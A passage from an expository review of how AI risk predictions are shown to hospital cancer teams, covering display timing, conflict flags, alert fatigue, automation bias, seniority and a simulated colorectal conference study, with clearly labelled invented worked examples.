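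### Committing to a plan first

If accuracy does not settle which order is better, the best reason to show the prediction afterwards is that it makes disagreement visible. Once a surgeon has said "operate next week", everyone can see whether the prediction conflicts with that plan. If the prediction came first, the surgeon may already have adjusted the plan, and nobody, including the surgeon, can tell by how much.

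Patients may also prefer that the team give its opinion before seeing the prediction. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people reading fictional consultations were wary of doctors who used AI for diagnosis, but not when the doctor had made an independent assessment first. Their willingness to follow the doctor's advice varied much less.

If the team sees the prediction after giving its opinion, people may defend the plan they have already stated, particularly a senior clinician in front of junior colleagues. Stated plans can still change. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, in *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, followed a tumour board at a cancer centre in India between 2016 and 2018. The board decided on each patient, then saw the recommendation of Watson for Oncology, and changed its decision in 136 cases (13.6%). In just over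 half of these, the board said that Watson had supplied recent evidence for a newer treatment. The researchers counted every change as a gain but did not report whether the patients fared better, and one of them had retired from IBM Research, part of the company that made Watson.

The review *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* identified only one study that counted how often a board changed its decision after seeing an AI's output. The decisions were about chemotherapy for stage II colon cancer. When researchers brought back the cases where the board and the AI had disagreed and showed the board the AI's output, it changed its decision in about half of them, or about 15% of all cases.

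In *Impact of the 12-gene recurrence score assay on deciding adjuvant chemotherapy*, individual physicians recorded a plan for patients with colon cancer, received a genetic estimate of the risk of relapse, and then changed 40% of their recommendations. Surgeons' plans also change in meetings without any software. Across the 216 cases in *Evaluating Treatment Plan Modifications from Surgeons’ Initial Recommendations*, the board kept the surgeon's plan in 38.4%, added to it in 36.6% and replaced it in 25.0%.

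These figures show that people can change their minds after committing to a plan, but none of the studies compared plans stated aloud with plans not yet stated. Stating a plan may still make a team less willing to change it. Asking for "the plan so far" rather than a decision might make the plan easier to change.

The risk is smaller when the prediction agrees with an opinion the team has already given. The team may treat the agreement as independent confirmation, although the model may have used the same incomplete facts. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some kept their rating but changed their confidence, mostly because they trusted the AI over their own first judgement. A matching prediction should therefore not end the discussion if someone still wants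 to continue it.

For planned treatment, the better default is to show the prediction after the team has made a provisional plan. The experiments don't show that this order leads to better decisions, but it adds a few seconds when the prediction and the plan agree, and it reveals the conflicts that the display is meant to catch. Discussing each conflict takes additional minutes.

### One patient, three orders

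The invented case of the 74-year-old woman with colon cancer shows how this might work. Her surgeon thinks she is fit and wants to operate next week. The panel shows a prediction of 20 in 100 and places her in group D, which calls for four weeks of preparation. The specialist nurse knows the patient has lost weight and can no longer climb the stairs.

When the prediction comes first, the coordinator shows the panel before anyone gives an opinion, and the surgeon begins, "She's high risk on paper." The team then listens to the patient's history with frailty in mind. The nurse's remark is easy to make because it fits what people already think, and they agree on preparation in the usual two and a half minutes. The team doesn't learn that the surgeon would have operated next week without the prediction.

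Suppose instead that the panel is visible throughout, in its usual place beside the history. The radiologist is showing the scans on the other screen, and only the oncologist reads the panel. The team will discuss preparation if the oncologist mentions the figure. But the oncologist may assume the surgeon has also seen it and say nothing, and then the woman has her operation next week without that discussion.

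When the prediction is shown after the team gives its opinion, the surgeon proposes surgery next week, and the coordinator then clicks to reveal a prediction that conflicts with that plan. The surgeon answers that the patient walked into the clinic unaided, which prompts the nurse to mention the stairs. The team changes the plan, and the case takes perhaps a minute longer. But the surgeon might also have dismissed the prediction, having just told the team that the patient was fit.

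Suppose the model used an old blood result and her real risk is 6 in 100. If the team sees the prediction first, they may mistake a fit woman for a frail one when they hear her history, and delay her operation for a month. If they see it after giving their opinion, the surgeon already has a plan and reasons to weigh against it, and someone is more likely to check the date of the blood test. If the prediction is visible throughout, the outcome again depends on who was looking at it.

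In the simulated meetings that Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues describe in *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support*, many of the team questioned whether to operate on a woman with a bleeding tumour, until one surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" Most of them then supported surgery. The researchers varied what the teams saw but not when they saw it, so we can't tell from this study whether the doubt would have arisen if the surgeon had stated a plan first.

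### Groups, and slides sent round beforehand

The experiments that compared showing a prediction before and after an opinion tested people working alone. In a group, the team's provisional plan may be one person's view. *Multidisciplinary Decision-Making and Integrated Strategies in Stage III Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* describes an exercise in which groups of specialists discussed how to begin treating a patient who could have a whole lung removed. Only two groups reached a shared decision, and in the others one specialist's opinion prevailed. If the prediction is shown last, the rest of the team may hear such a specialist's strong opinion before they see it.

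The limited evidence from groups favours showing information early. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes studies by Gürkan and Yan in which a chatbot gave teams extra facts relevant to their task. The chatbot improved information sharing and decision quality most when it intervened early in the discussion. This result may not apply to predictions, because a prediction gives the team a conclusion rather than another fact to weigh.

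Many teams also see the cases before they meet. *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* describes a hospital in Van, Turkey, where the primary physician sends each patient's information to all board members a week ahead. If that information includes the prediction, members who read it will see the prediction before they give an opinion, and waiting to show it in the meeting will no longer protect their judgement. Other members will see the prediction for the first time in the meeting, and the team will not know who had already seen it.

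The simplest remedy is to send the pack without the prediction and add the panel on the morning of the meeting, when the slide needs fresh data anyway. For difficult cases, the four or five people who will discuss the patient could each send in a provisional plan, though this takes more work. Their views would then be independent of one another and of the model, and a specialist nurse who seldom gets to speak would have an opinion on record before the surgeon opened the case. Whether clinicians would do this every week, and whether it would improve their decisions, is untested.

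## Flagging disagreement: false alarms, ignored alerts and added minutes

Once a team has stated a provisional plan, software can compare it with the prediction and signal a conflict. A strong signal makes the team less likely to overlook a useful disagreement, but it also makes the team spend more time on false alarms, when its own plan was right. Hospitals have faced this trade-off for at least 20 years with the alerts in their record systems, although a clinician usually deals with those alone.

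### Four strengths of signal

| Signal | What the team sees | Plan recorded first? | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant panel | The same lines in the same place for every patient | No | Nobody notices the conflict |
| Changing panel | The usual panel, with a thick border and the words "Differs from plan" when there is a conflict | Yes | People stop reacting to the border after many false disagreements |
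| Flag for the chair | A message that the person running the meeting must answer aloud before the next case | Yes | Every false disagreement takes minutes, or the chair gives a stock answer |
| Panel only on conflict | An empty space for most patients, and a prediction when there is a conflict | Yes | The team takes the empty space for agreement |

The last column is inferred from experience with other alerts, because there seems to be no trial that compares these signals in meetings.

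The chair's flag is an interruptive alert, because somebody must answer or dismiss it before work continues. The changing panel is less intrusive. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* describes a similar design at the University of California, San Francisco, where a coloured message at the side of the screen prompts anaesthetists to change their practice. The system's designers wanted a message that was easy to see but needed no answer, because a pop-up might appear during an emergency.

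Every signal except the constant panel needs a record of the team's plan. Somebody has to enter the plan in a form the software can compare with the prediction, for instance by choosing "surgery within two weeks" or "surgery after preparation" from a short menu. The hospital also has to decide in advance which predictions conflict with which plans. For the invented 74-year-old with colon cancer, a 20% risk of death conflicts with surgery next week but not with surgery after four weeks of preparation. If choosing from the menu takes ten seconds, a list of 30 patients takes five minutes, even when there are no conflicts. If the team revises its plan, somebody has to update the entry, or the flag for the old plan will stay on the screen.

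The team must also enter its plan before anyone sees the prediction. Otherwise, it may adjust the plan to match the prediction, and the software would have no disagreement to flag.

If a panel appears only when the tool disagrees, the team will probably take an empty space to mean that the tool agrees. But the space may also be empty because data were missing, the software failed or the model does not cover this kind of patient. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* reports a one-month trial of HemaGuide, a system that recommends treatment for blood cancers. Only 64 of 92 consecutive tumour board cases met the researchers' criteria. If a hospital ran the tool only on cases like those 64, the other 28 patients would also have an empty space on their slides, even though the tool had not assessed them.

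Real agreement can also mislead. In the 30 cases of *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, the board and the AI tended to depart from German guidelines in the same patients. Only one case had a major difference in the AI's recommendation while the board followed the guideline fully. Departing from a guideline is not always a mistake, but a tool that makes mistakes on the same patients as the team will miss some of the errors it is meant to catch. A short status line, such as "Fits plan" or "Not assessed", would at least distinguish agreement from a missing estimate, though the panel would then always be on display again.

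### How often a flag would appear

The number of flags depends heavily on what the hospital counts as a disagreement. Birsin, Jeral and colleagues (2025), in *Stage II colon cancer*, compared ChatGPT-5's recommendations with a team's decisions on chemotherapy after surgery for 179 patients. The AI and the team agreed in 70.4% of cases when choosing between no chemotherapy, a single type of drug and a stronger combination. Agreement rose to 91.1% when the only question was whether to give chemotherapy at all. In a meeting of 30 such patients, flagging every difference among the three options would produce about nine flags, while flagging only disagreements over whether to give chemotherapy would produce about three.

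When the AI and the team disagreed, the AI usually recommended more treatment. They disagreed more often about patients aged 70 or over and those in poorer general condition, so many flags would concern the patients the team is most likely to have good reason to treat less.

Other comparisons give a similarly wide range. HemaGuide produced its recommendations the day before each meeting, the board decided without seeing them, and the two agreed in 53 of 64 cases. That would mean about five flags in 30 cases. The review *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* reports 62–76% agreement between AI systems and cancer teams, which would mean seven to eleven flags. *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer* reports 10% disagreement when the board recommended drug treatment, either before surgery or as palliative care, but 37% when it recommended an operation and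 50% when it wanted more tests. These groups had 6 to 19 patients each.

Few of these studies assessed whether the AI or the board was right. One that did, from Hyderabad in India, compared ChatGPT with a cancer board on 106 cases and found full agreement in 54.7%, partial agreement in 33% and outright disagreement in 12.3%. It is summarised in *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*, in the European Society for Medical Oncology's ESMO Daily Reporter. Among the 35 cases of partial agreement, the AI's recommendation was judged preferable in 21 and the board's in 14. On a list of 30 cases, a hospital that flagged only outright disagreement would have about four flags and would leave out the cases of partial agreement, many of them useful. Flagging both kinds would produce about 14 flags, close to half the list.

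### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Alert fatigue is the declining response to unhelpful alerts. Its usual measure is the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss before carrying on as they intended. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports override rates for drug interaction warnings of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 7,098 such warnings on 92,272 orders at one hospital, where physicians overrode 92% of the warnings. It also cites early studies with override rates of 58%, 88% and 95%, and recent ones with 91%, 94% and 96%, so clinicians have not become much more willing to accept these warnings over two decades of development.

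High override rates do not prove that clinicians are careless. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that clinicians may override an alert because it is a duplicate, because it concerns a known exception, or because they have made a justified clinical decision. For example, a doctor may prescribe two interacting drugs on purpose and monitor the patient. The drug-event review describes a large academic hospital whose system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were judged clinically insignificant on later inspection. A clinician there who dismissed every alert would usually have been right, but would have missed about four significant alerts per admission.

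Alert fatigue is harmful because, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians dismiss true warnings along with false ones. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* adds that repeated inappropriate alerts lead clinicians to accept fewer alerts. The equivalent in a team meeting would be a flag on every patient over 80, every week.

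Clinicians seem to accept alerts more often when they are fewer and more specific. The academic hospital withdrew its system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut alerts by 75% and improved acceptance. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* followed 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers, and clinicians overrode only 37%. The rate was 30% for patients with the more severe form and 39% for the milder form, and it ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. Rheumatologists prescribe these painkillers routinely, so they may have had better reasons to override or may simply have been more used to the message, and specialists in a team meeting are in much the same position.

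These figures give some support to grading alerts, so that only the serious ones interrupt. Hospital staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said that how much an alert interrupts should match how critical the problem is and what work it interrupts. The study also found that administrators judged an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, while clinicians looked for changes in care and benefit to patients. A hospital that buys a flag for its meetings should decide early which definition of success it will use.

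### Stronger signals and what patients gained

Interruptive alerts get more response than quiet ones. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) compared the two in a randomised trial in American neurology clinics, using a model that predicts suicide attempts. When a patient's predicted risk reached 2%, the clinician saw either a pop-up or only a notice, "elevated suicide risk score", in the summary panel of the record. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 121 of 289 visits (42%) with the pop-up and in 12 of 307 (4%) with only the notice.

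The quiet notice, which looks much like a constant panel in the corner of a slide, may have had no effect. In the same clinics a year earlier, with no alert, clinicians had documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits. The pop-up's effect was also smaller than it first appears, because the notes recorded an assessment in only 63 of the 121 visits where the clinician had chosen to do one. Some clinicians may have clicked "yes" because it was the quickest way to clear the screen. The trial could not show whether patients benefited, since none in either group had a recorded suicide attempt or episode of suicidal thoughts in the next 30 days.

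A larger trial did measure patient outcomes. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomised 6,030 patients in six American hospitals whose kidney function had dropped suddenly. For half of them, a pop-up appeared whenever a clinician who could order treatment opened the patient's record. It named the problem and linked to a set of relevant tests. Once a clinician had agreed or disagreed with the alert, they did not see it again for 48 hours.

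The pop-up alert was almost never wrong, since only 11 patients turned out not to have kidney injury. It changed care slightly. Clinicians ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with the alert and 34.8% without it, and recorded the kidney injury for 70% with the alert and 63% without it. But 21.3% of patients with the alert got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of those without it.

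In the two non-teaching hospitals, the alert may have done harm. Of their 765 patients, 15.6% died in the alert group and 8.6% in the group without alerts. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), and the death rate in the two years before the trial had also been 8.6%. But the researchers separated teaching from non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results, and they treat the finding as a hypothesis. Neither the extra fluids nor the number of other alerts explained the higher death rate. The researchers suggest that the pop-up may have distracted clinicians from more important care, or pushed them to act when nothing was needed.

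Later evidence is only somewhat more favourable. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the kidney injury and more consultations with kidney specialists, but not with fewer deaths. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, tested an alert combined with a package of care in a randomised trial of 2,208 patients. Clinicians made more diagnoses and gave more treatment, but patients did no better. In a team meeting, a correct flag can be noticed and acted on but still be useless if nobody has an effective next step. A flag for group D is more useful in a hospital that can deliver the four weeks of preparation.

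### From one clinician to a room

A meeting would produce far fewer flags than a ward computer. At five flags a week, a team would see about 250 a year, while clinicians at the academic hospital faced 48 alerts for a single admission. Volume is therefore less of a danger, but a team will still learn to distrust the flags if four in five turn out to be false.

A chair who dismisses a flag in a meeting does so in front of colleagues who can object, so a careless dismissal is harder than it is for a clinician at a keyboard, who can close a pop-up in a second without anyone knowing. A false flag also takes more staff time in a meeting, because three minutes of discussion with 18 people in the room (the average attendance in Hamburg) uses 54 minutes of staff time. If the chair alone answers the flags, one tired person's habits may determine how the whole team treats them.

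The decisions differ too. In the suicide trial, the alert prompted clinicians to ask the patient a few questions, a small burden if the prediction was wrong. In a cancer meeting, a wrong flag may lead to a cancelled operation.

The chair's flag most closely resembles the soft stop in record systems, a prompt that asks for one more click or a short reason before the user goes on. A hard stop blocks the action. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reports in its background section that hard stops often lead to unsafe workarounds, while prompts that ask for a written justification have reduced inappropriate prescribing. In the paper's own test, an added confirmation step raised acceptance of an AI's mental-health assessments by 23%. However, a program simulated the clinicians using rules the researchers had set, so the test cannot show how people would respond. Higher acceptance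 is also not the aim, since it includes acceptance of wrong advice.

Bräuner and colleagues' simulated colorectal meetings come closer to a real team meeting. Each of four hospitals held four meetings on six patients each, with the cases shown as free text or in an application, and with or without the model's risk group. None of these four versions included a signal that responded to the team's own plan. The alert trials are a fair guide to the direction of the effects, with quiet signals getting little response and frequent false ones getting less and less, but their percentages should not be applied to meetings.

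### A meeting of 30 cases

A hypothetical meeting illustrates the possible downsides of flagging disagreement. The team discusses 30 patients in 120 minutes and would reach the wrong plan for three of them (10%). The tool contradicts the team in 70% of those cases and in 10% of the 27 cases where the team is right.

useful disagreements = 3 × 0.7 = 2.1

false disagreements = 27 × 0.1 = 2.7

share that is useful = 2.1 ÷ (2.1 + 2.7) = 44%

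If each of the 4.8 disagreements takes three extra minutes, the total is 14.4 minutes, or 12% of the meeting. A British breast team working at its usual speed would finish 30 cases in about 73 minutes, so the same 14.4 minutes would equal 20% of its time.

The share of useful disagreements falls quickly as the team gets better. If the team errs in only 3% of cases, the tool disagrees with an average of 0.63 wrong plans and 2.9 right ones per meeting, so only 18% of disagreements are useful. The tool is as accurate as before, but there are fewer errors for it to find and slightly more sound plans for it to question. More than half of such meetings would have no useful disagreements, so the team could go for weeks without seeing the tool correctly question a plan.

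Flagging disagreements takes discussion time and will sometimes lead the team to give up a sound plan. Suppose the team switches to the tool's plan in half of the useful disagreements and a quarter of the false ones, as in the example at the start. The last column shows the number of plans made better minus the number made worse.

| Change to the example | Useful | False | Share useful | Extra minutes | Net better plans |
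|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 44% | 14.4 | +0.4 |
| Team wrong in 20% of cases | 4.2 | 2.4 | 64% | 19.8 | +1.5 |
| Team wrong in 3% of cases | 0.6 | 2.9 | 18% | 10.6 | −0.4 |
| Tool contradicts only 40% of wrong plans | 1.2 | 2.7 | 31% | 11.7 | −0.1 |
| Tool contradicts 5% of sound plans | 2.1 | 1.4 | 61% | 10.4 | +0.7 |
| Tool contradicts 25% of sound plans | 2.1 | 6.8 | 24% | 26.6 | −0.6 |

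The flag breaks even when one disagreement in three is useful. Below that, it makes the team's plans worse on balance, even if the extra minutes do no harm. With this tool, the team would have to be wrong about at least two patients in 30 for the flag to break even. The bottom row is plausible because it implies disagreement in about 30% of cases, the rate Birsin's group found with three treatment options.

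Above the turning point, the gain still has to justify the time. In the original example, a net three patients get a better plan over eight meetings, which take 115 extra minutes in total, nearly the length of another meeting. With 18 people present, each better plan takes about 11 hours of staff time. That is much easier to justify if the new plan saves a life than if it adds one scan to the follow-up.

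The team's judgement changes the result more than most improvements to the tool. If the team switched in three quarters of the useful disagreements and one in twelve of the false ones, the same flags and 14.4 minutes would yield 1.35 better plans per meeting, more than three times as many. The turning point would drop to one useful disagreement in ten. Showing evidence beside the prediction, such as the date of the blood test behind it, may therefore help more than a brighter flag.

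All the inputs here are invented, and the hardest to find out is how often the team is wrong. The studies of agreement show how often the tool and the team differ, and a hospital can measure that for its own cases. But someone has to review the cases afterwards, as in Hyderabad, to separate the useful disagreements from the false alarms.

### How long disagreement takes

The best comparison of agreement and disagreement with a model comes from a study of healthcare staff working alone. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 doctors, nurses and other staff whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19. A tool called CORONET recommended one or the other. It showed only a score for the first five patients and added charts explaining the score for the other five.

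| Display | Median time when the person agreed with the tool | Median time when the person disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 48 s | 61 s |
| Score and explanation | 38 s | 84 s |

With the explanation, disagreeing took 46 seconds longer than agreeing, a statistically significant difference. Everyone saw the cases in the same order, so practice may have made the later ones quicker. Some of the extra time may also be due to harder cases rather than the disagreement itself. At 46 seconds each, the 4.8 disagreements in the invented meeting would take less than four minutes. But that time is for people working alone, and a team would also have to discuss the disagreement. In the filmed British breast meeting, the discussion that followed the nurse's question about the abscess took three minutes. If each disagreement took five minutes, the total would be 24 minutes, a fifth of the meeting.

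Other studies measured a tool's effect on all cases, whether or not the clinician disagreed with it. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), 16 Chinese clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics judged the risk for ten real, anonymised patients, five with a tool called AICare and five without. The tool showed how the predicted risk had changed from visit to visit, the main factors behind it and a written summary. The researchers had usable screen recordings from 12 clinicians.

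The average time per case was about the same with AICare (118 seconds) as without it (113). The nine senior clinicians took longer with it (132 seconds against 114), and the three juniors were faster (75 against 111). Neither difference was statistically significant, and three juniors are too few to conclude much from. In the recordings, the seniors inspected points on the risk curve about twice per case and the juniors less than once. The seniors also compared past trends with current results more often, which may be how they spent the extra time. One chief physician spent a long time testing the system's logic against her own.

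The accuracy results fit that pattern, but the evidence is even weaker. In the kidney group at one hospital, accuracy with the tool rose from 56% to 80% among the five seniors and fell from 73% to 60% among the three juniors, though neither change was significant. Confidence rose significantly with the tool across all 16 clinicians. The extra 18 seconds a senior spent on each case would add nine minutes to a 30-case meeting, and the checking would happen for every patient, even when the tool and clinician agree.

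In narrow, repetitive tasks, AI tends to save time. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* reports that the median reading time fell from 6 seconds to 3 with AI, although two of the six readers got no faster. In *World of ScoreCraft*, an experiment with technologists who classify stages of sleep, a wrong recommendation added only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds to each decision. *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board* covers a larger task, reaching a diagnosis and treatment plan. All the doctors needed more than 30 minutes before they had the tool, but after six months 68% finished within 30. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence about time spent at a desk than about time spent in the meeting.

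A disagreement can lead to extra tests and delays after the meeting, which a count of minutes in the room does not include. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, researchers asked cardiologists what they would do if an AI reading of a heart scan contradicted their own. The most common answer was to order more investigations, and many said they would seek a second opinion. If a third of the false disagreements in the invented meeting led to another test, about one patient a week would have an unnecessary scan or a delayed treatment.

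### The wrong advice that raises no flag

Quick agreement with a prediction may hide a worse problem than the delay caused by disagreement. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output uncritically, can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation and to overlook a problem because no warning appeared.

Wysocki's group built two of the ten cases to test whether participants would follow a wrong recommendation. Both patients needed admission because of complications of their cancer treatment, which CORONET does not take into account, so it wrongly recommended sending them home. In one case, shown without an explanation, 15 of the 23 participants (65%) followed the tool. In the other, shown with an explanation, 11 did (48%). When the tool was right, participants made the correct decision nearly 90% of the time. The explanation may have helped, but the comparison is weak because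 the two patients were different.

No conflict flag would have appeared for those 15 people, because their decision matched the tool's. A flag protects against the team's own errors only if the team reached its plan independently, so it can't protect against an error the team took from the tool. To guard against that, the team has to enter its plan before seeing the prediction and know what the model leaves out. For a tool like CORONET, "Does not count infection or recent chemotherapy" would be a useful line on a backup slide.

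### Keeping the strong flag for a few cases

Grading flags can reduce false alarms and added minutes while keeping some of the benefit. Suppose the hospital reserves the chair's flag for large conflicts with serious consequences, such as surgery next week for a patient in group D. This stricter rule might flag 50% of the wrong plans instead of 70%, and 3% of the sound ones instead of 10%. In the invented meeting, that gives 1.5 useful and 0.8 false disagreements, so 65% are useful. They take about seven minutes instead of 14.4, and the net gain rises from 0.4 to 0.55 better plans because the team abandons fewer sound ones. If the team errs in only 3% of cases, the stricter rule has almost no net effect, whereas the looser one did harm.

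Smaller disagreements can be shown in the changing panel, which needs no answer. For example, an estimate of 16% against a cut-off of 15% should not trigger the chair's flag, because the next blood test could bring it back under the cut-off. A wide range around the estimate is another reason to use the panel instead of the flag.

The constant panel remains the sensible choice for a hospital that does not yet know how often its tool and team disagree, or how often the tool is right when they do. The panel needs no menu, conflict rules or software that tracks the plan, and somebody can read the figure aloud once the plan is stated, so it is hard to miss. If the hospital later adds a flag for the chair, it should first decide when it would withdraw it, for example if fewer than one in three flags prove useful over several months.

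## When the prediction contradicts the team: hierarchy, argument and overruling

Once someone notices that the displayed prediction contradicts the team's view, the outcome depends on who is willing to argue and who has the final say. The designers of the heart-pump slide hoped that showing the conflict would push senior physicians to explain their reasoning and let junior staff object by pointing to the chart, but they used invented patients, so they could not observe whether this would happen.

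Showing the prediction to everyone could also do harm. A surgeon with a sound reason to operate may keep quiet, because contradicting a number in front of 18 colleagues is uncomfortable, and the others may take the silence for agreement. Or the surgeon may dismiss the number with a remark such as "that model always exaggerates", which can replace the judgements the other doctors would have made separately, including that of an oncologist who would have taken the warning seriously.

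Some trauma clinicians in a study by Mastrianni and colleagues worried that rejecting an AI recommendation could make team members distrust one another. A surgical resident expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency, assuming that its developers had trained it to the best standard. Another resident thought that ignoring it would be hard but possible, since doctors already disagree with test results. Physicians who helped design the display still wanted the whole team to see it, so that everyone would have the same information.

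### Who gives way

Most figures on overruling come from people working alone. In the trauma experiment, many clinicians had already chosen an answer when the recommendation appeared. They corrected 15 of the 66 wrong answers that correct advice contradicted (23%) and abandoned two of the 31 right answers that wrong advice contradicted (6%). They changed their answers less often than the invented team in the earlier examples, but were better at telling useful disagreements from false ones. At these rates, a flag would do more good than harm if more than about 22% of disagreements were useful, but this estimate is rough because it depends partly on just two abandoned answers.

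Seniority seems to matter. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 assessments of images from inside the ear, and in 499 of them the AI contradicted the clinician's first diagnosis.

| Clinician | Conflicts with the AI | Accepted the AI's diagnosis | Right after refusing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 66% | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 187 | 84% | 14 of 30 |
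| Junior residents | 236 | 80% | 8 of 48 |

Clinicians who accepted the AI's diagnosis were right 96% of the time, so rejecting it was usually a mistake. Professors rejected it most often. Their rejections were better founded than those of junior residents, but still wrong more often than right. A team that simply follows its most senior member will reject the AI's diagnosis as readily as that person does, which leads to many errors with a tool this accurate but may protect patients from a poor one.

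Groups can also rely too much on a prediction. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang, Lu and colleagues compared how groups and individuals used an AI's advice to judge whether defendants would reoffend. The groups followed the AI more than the individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. When groups did overturn a wrong recommendation, they were more confident than individuals who did the same.

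The same researchers then tested a dissenter in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), where a language model argued against either the AI's recommendation or the group's majority opinion. Arguing against the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on the AI appropriately, and participants reported little extra workload. The participants were lay people, and the groups had no senior surgeon who usually makes the final decision. A clinical team could try the idea without software by asking one member to argue against the prediction whenever the team is about to drop its plan because of it.

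### Sixteen simulated conferences

The most complete study of clinical teams making decisions with a risk model is AID-SIM-2, published in July 2026 as *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*. Four hospitals in Denmark and Norway each held four simulated conferences in their usual meeting rooms. The cases came from 24 real patients who had undergone colorectal cancer surgery at another hospital at least a year earlier.

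The researchers divided the patients into four sets of six. Each set had one patient from the model's lowest risk group (A), one from B, two from C and two from the highest (D), so difficult cases were deliberately common. Every hospital discussed all four sets, each with a different display:

- the usual referral text
- the referral text with the model's risk group
- a structured overview in an application called MDT+, where each item, such as a blood result, always has the same position
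- the structured overview with the model's risk group

The teams made 96 decisions. For each patient, they proposed a treatment and assigned a risk group. A count from the published results shows how often the team's group differed from the model's. Each hospital's figure is out of six patients.

| Display | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral text | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 24 |
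| Text and risk group | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 of 24 |
| Structured overview | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Overview and risk group | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 24 |

These counts are weak evidence that putting the risk group beside the referral text made teams argue more. Seven of those eight differences came from two conferences, and a gap as large as three against eight would turn up about one time in six if the displays had no effect. Adding the risk group to the structured overview did not change the count.

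The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of a display. Each display covered the same 24 patients overall, but each hospital saw each set of patients only once, with one display. When hospital 3 differed from the model on four patients, the cause could have been the display, the team or that set of patients. Teams differed from the model once on the easiest set and seven times on the hardest. Every hospital also seems to have used the displays in the same order, so teams had the most practice when they reached the last one. Bräuner and colleagues conclude that the available support affected clinicians' estimates of risk, but these counts cannot establish that.

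The teams chose a lower risk group than the model 12 times and a higher one seven times, always by a single step. This is weak evidence that the teams were more optimistic, because nine of the 12 lower choices were for patients the model had put in group D, the highest group, where the teams could only differ by going lower. For patients in groups B and C, the teams went higher seven times and lower three times. They never differed from the model about a patient in group A.

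The nine differences in group D would matter most in practice, because those patients would receive a less intensive package of care before surgery. The study does not show whether the teams or the model judged them better. All 24 patients had had surgery more than a year before, so the researchers could in principle have compared both judgements with the patients' outcomes. They report no such comparison, and it would have settled little with so few patients.

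Teams that agreed about risk still disagreed about treatment, so a panel that shows a risk group does not settle most of the argument. Every team put patients 13 and 15 in group C, as the model did. Hospitals 1 and 2 proposed removing the right side of the colon in both cases, while hospitals 3 and 4 proposed immunotherapy. The proposals differed by hospital, regardless of which display the team had. For patient 28, one team proposed surgery if the patient was fit for it, one proposed palliative care, one proposed either of these, and one proposed radiation.

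The study could not test whether a display helps junior staff to object, because its 28 clinicians included no nurses or trainees. They were 19 specialist colorectal surgeons, three oncologists, three radiologists, two pathologists and one nuclear medicine specialist. In five of the 16 conferences, a researcher played the part of an absent specialist.

### The bleeding patient

One of the 24 patients was the woman whose team hesitated over surgery until a surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" The patient had several other illnesses, and her haemoglobin was 4.3 mmol/L (about 7 g/dL) even after transfusion.

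The surgeon did not dispute that she was at high risk, but named a cause of that risk that the operation would remove. Anyone in the room could check this against the case notes. The surgeon also spoke loudly, in a room full of surgeons, and nobody knows whether the same four words from a nurse would have changed the course of the discussion.

The screen may not have caused the hesitation. Bräuner and colleagues discuss the case as an example of what a model cannot grasp, but a participant interviewed afterwards placed it in "the first simulation", which by design showed no model output. If that memory is right, the team became cautious without seeing a prediction; otherwise, the label may have contributed. Either way, the discussion centred on a cause that somebody named, so a chair who hears only "she's high risk" should ask what is making the risk high and whether the operation would change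 it.

### What clinicians wanted from the model

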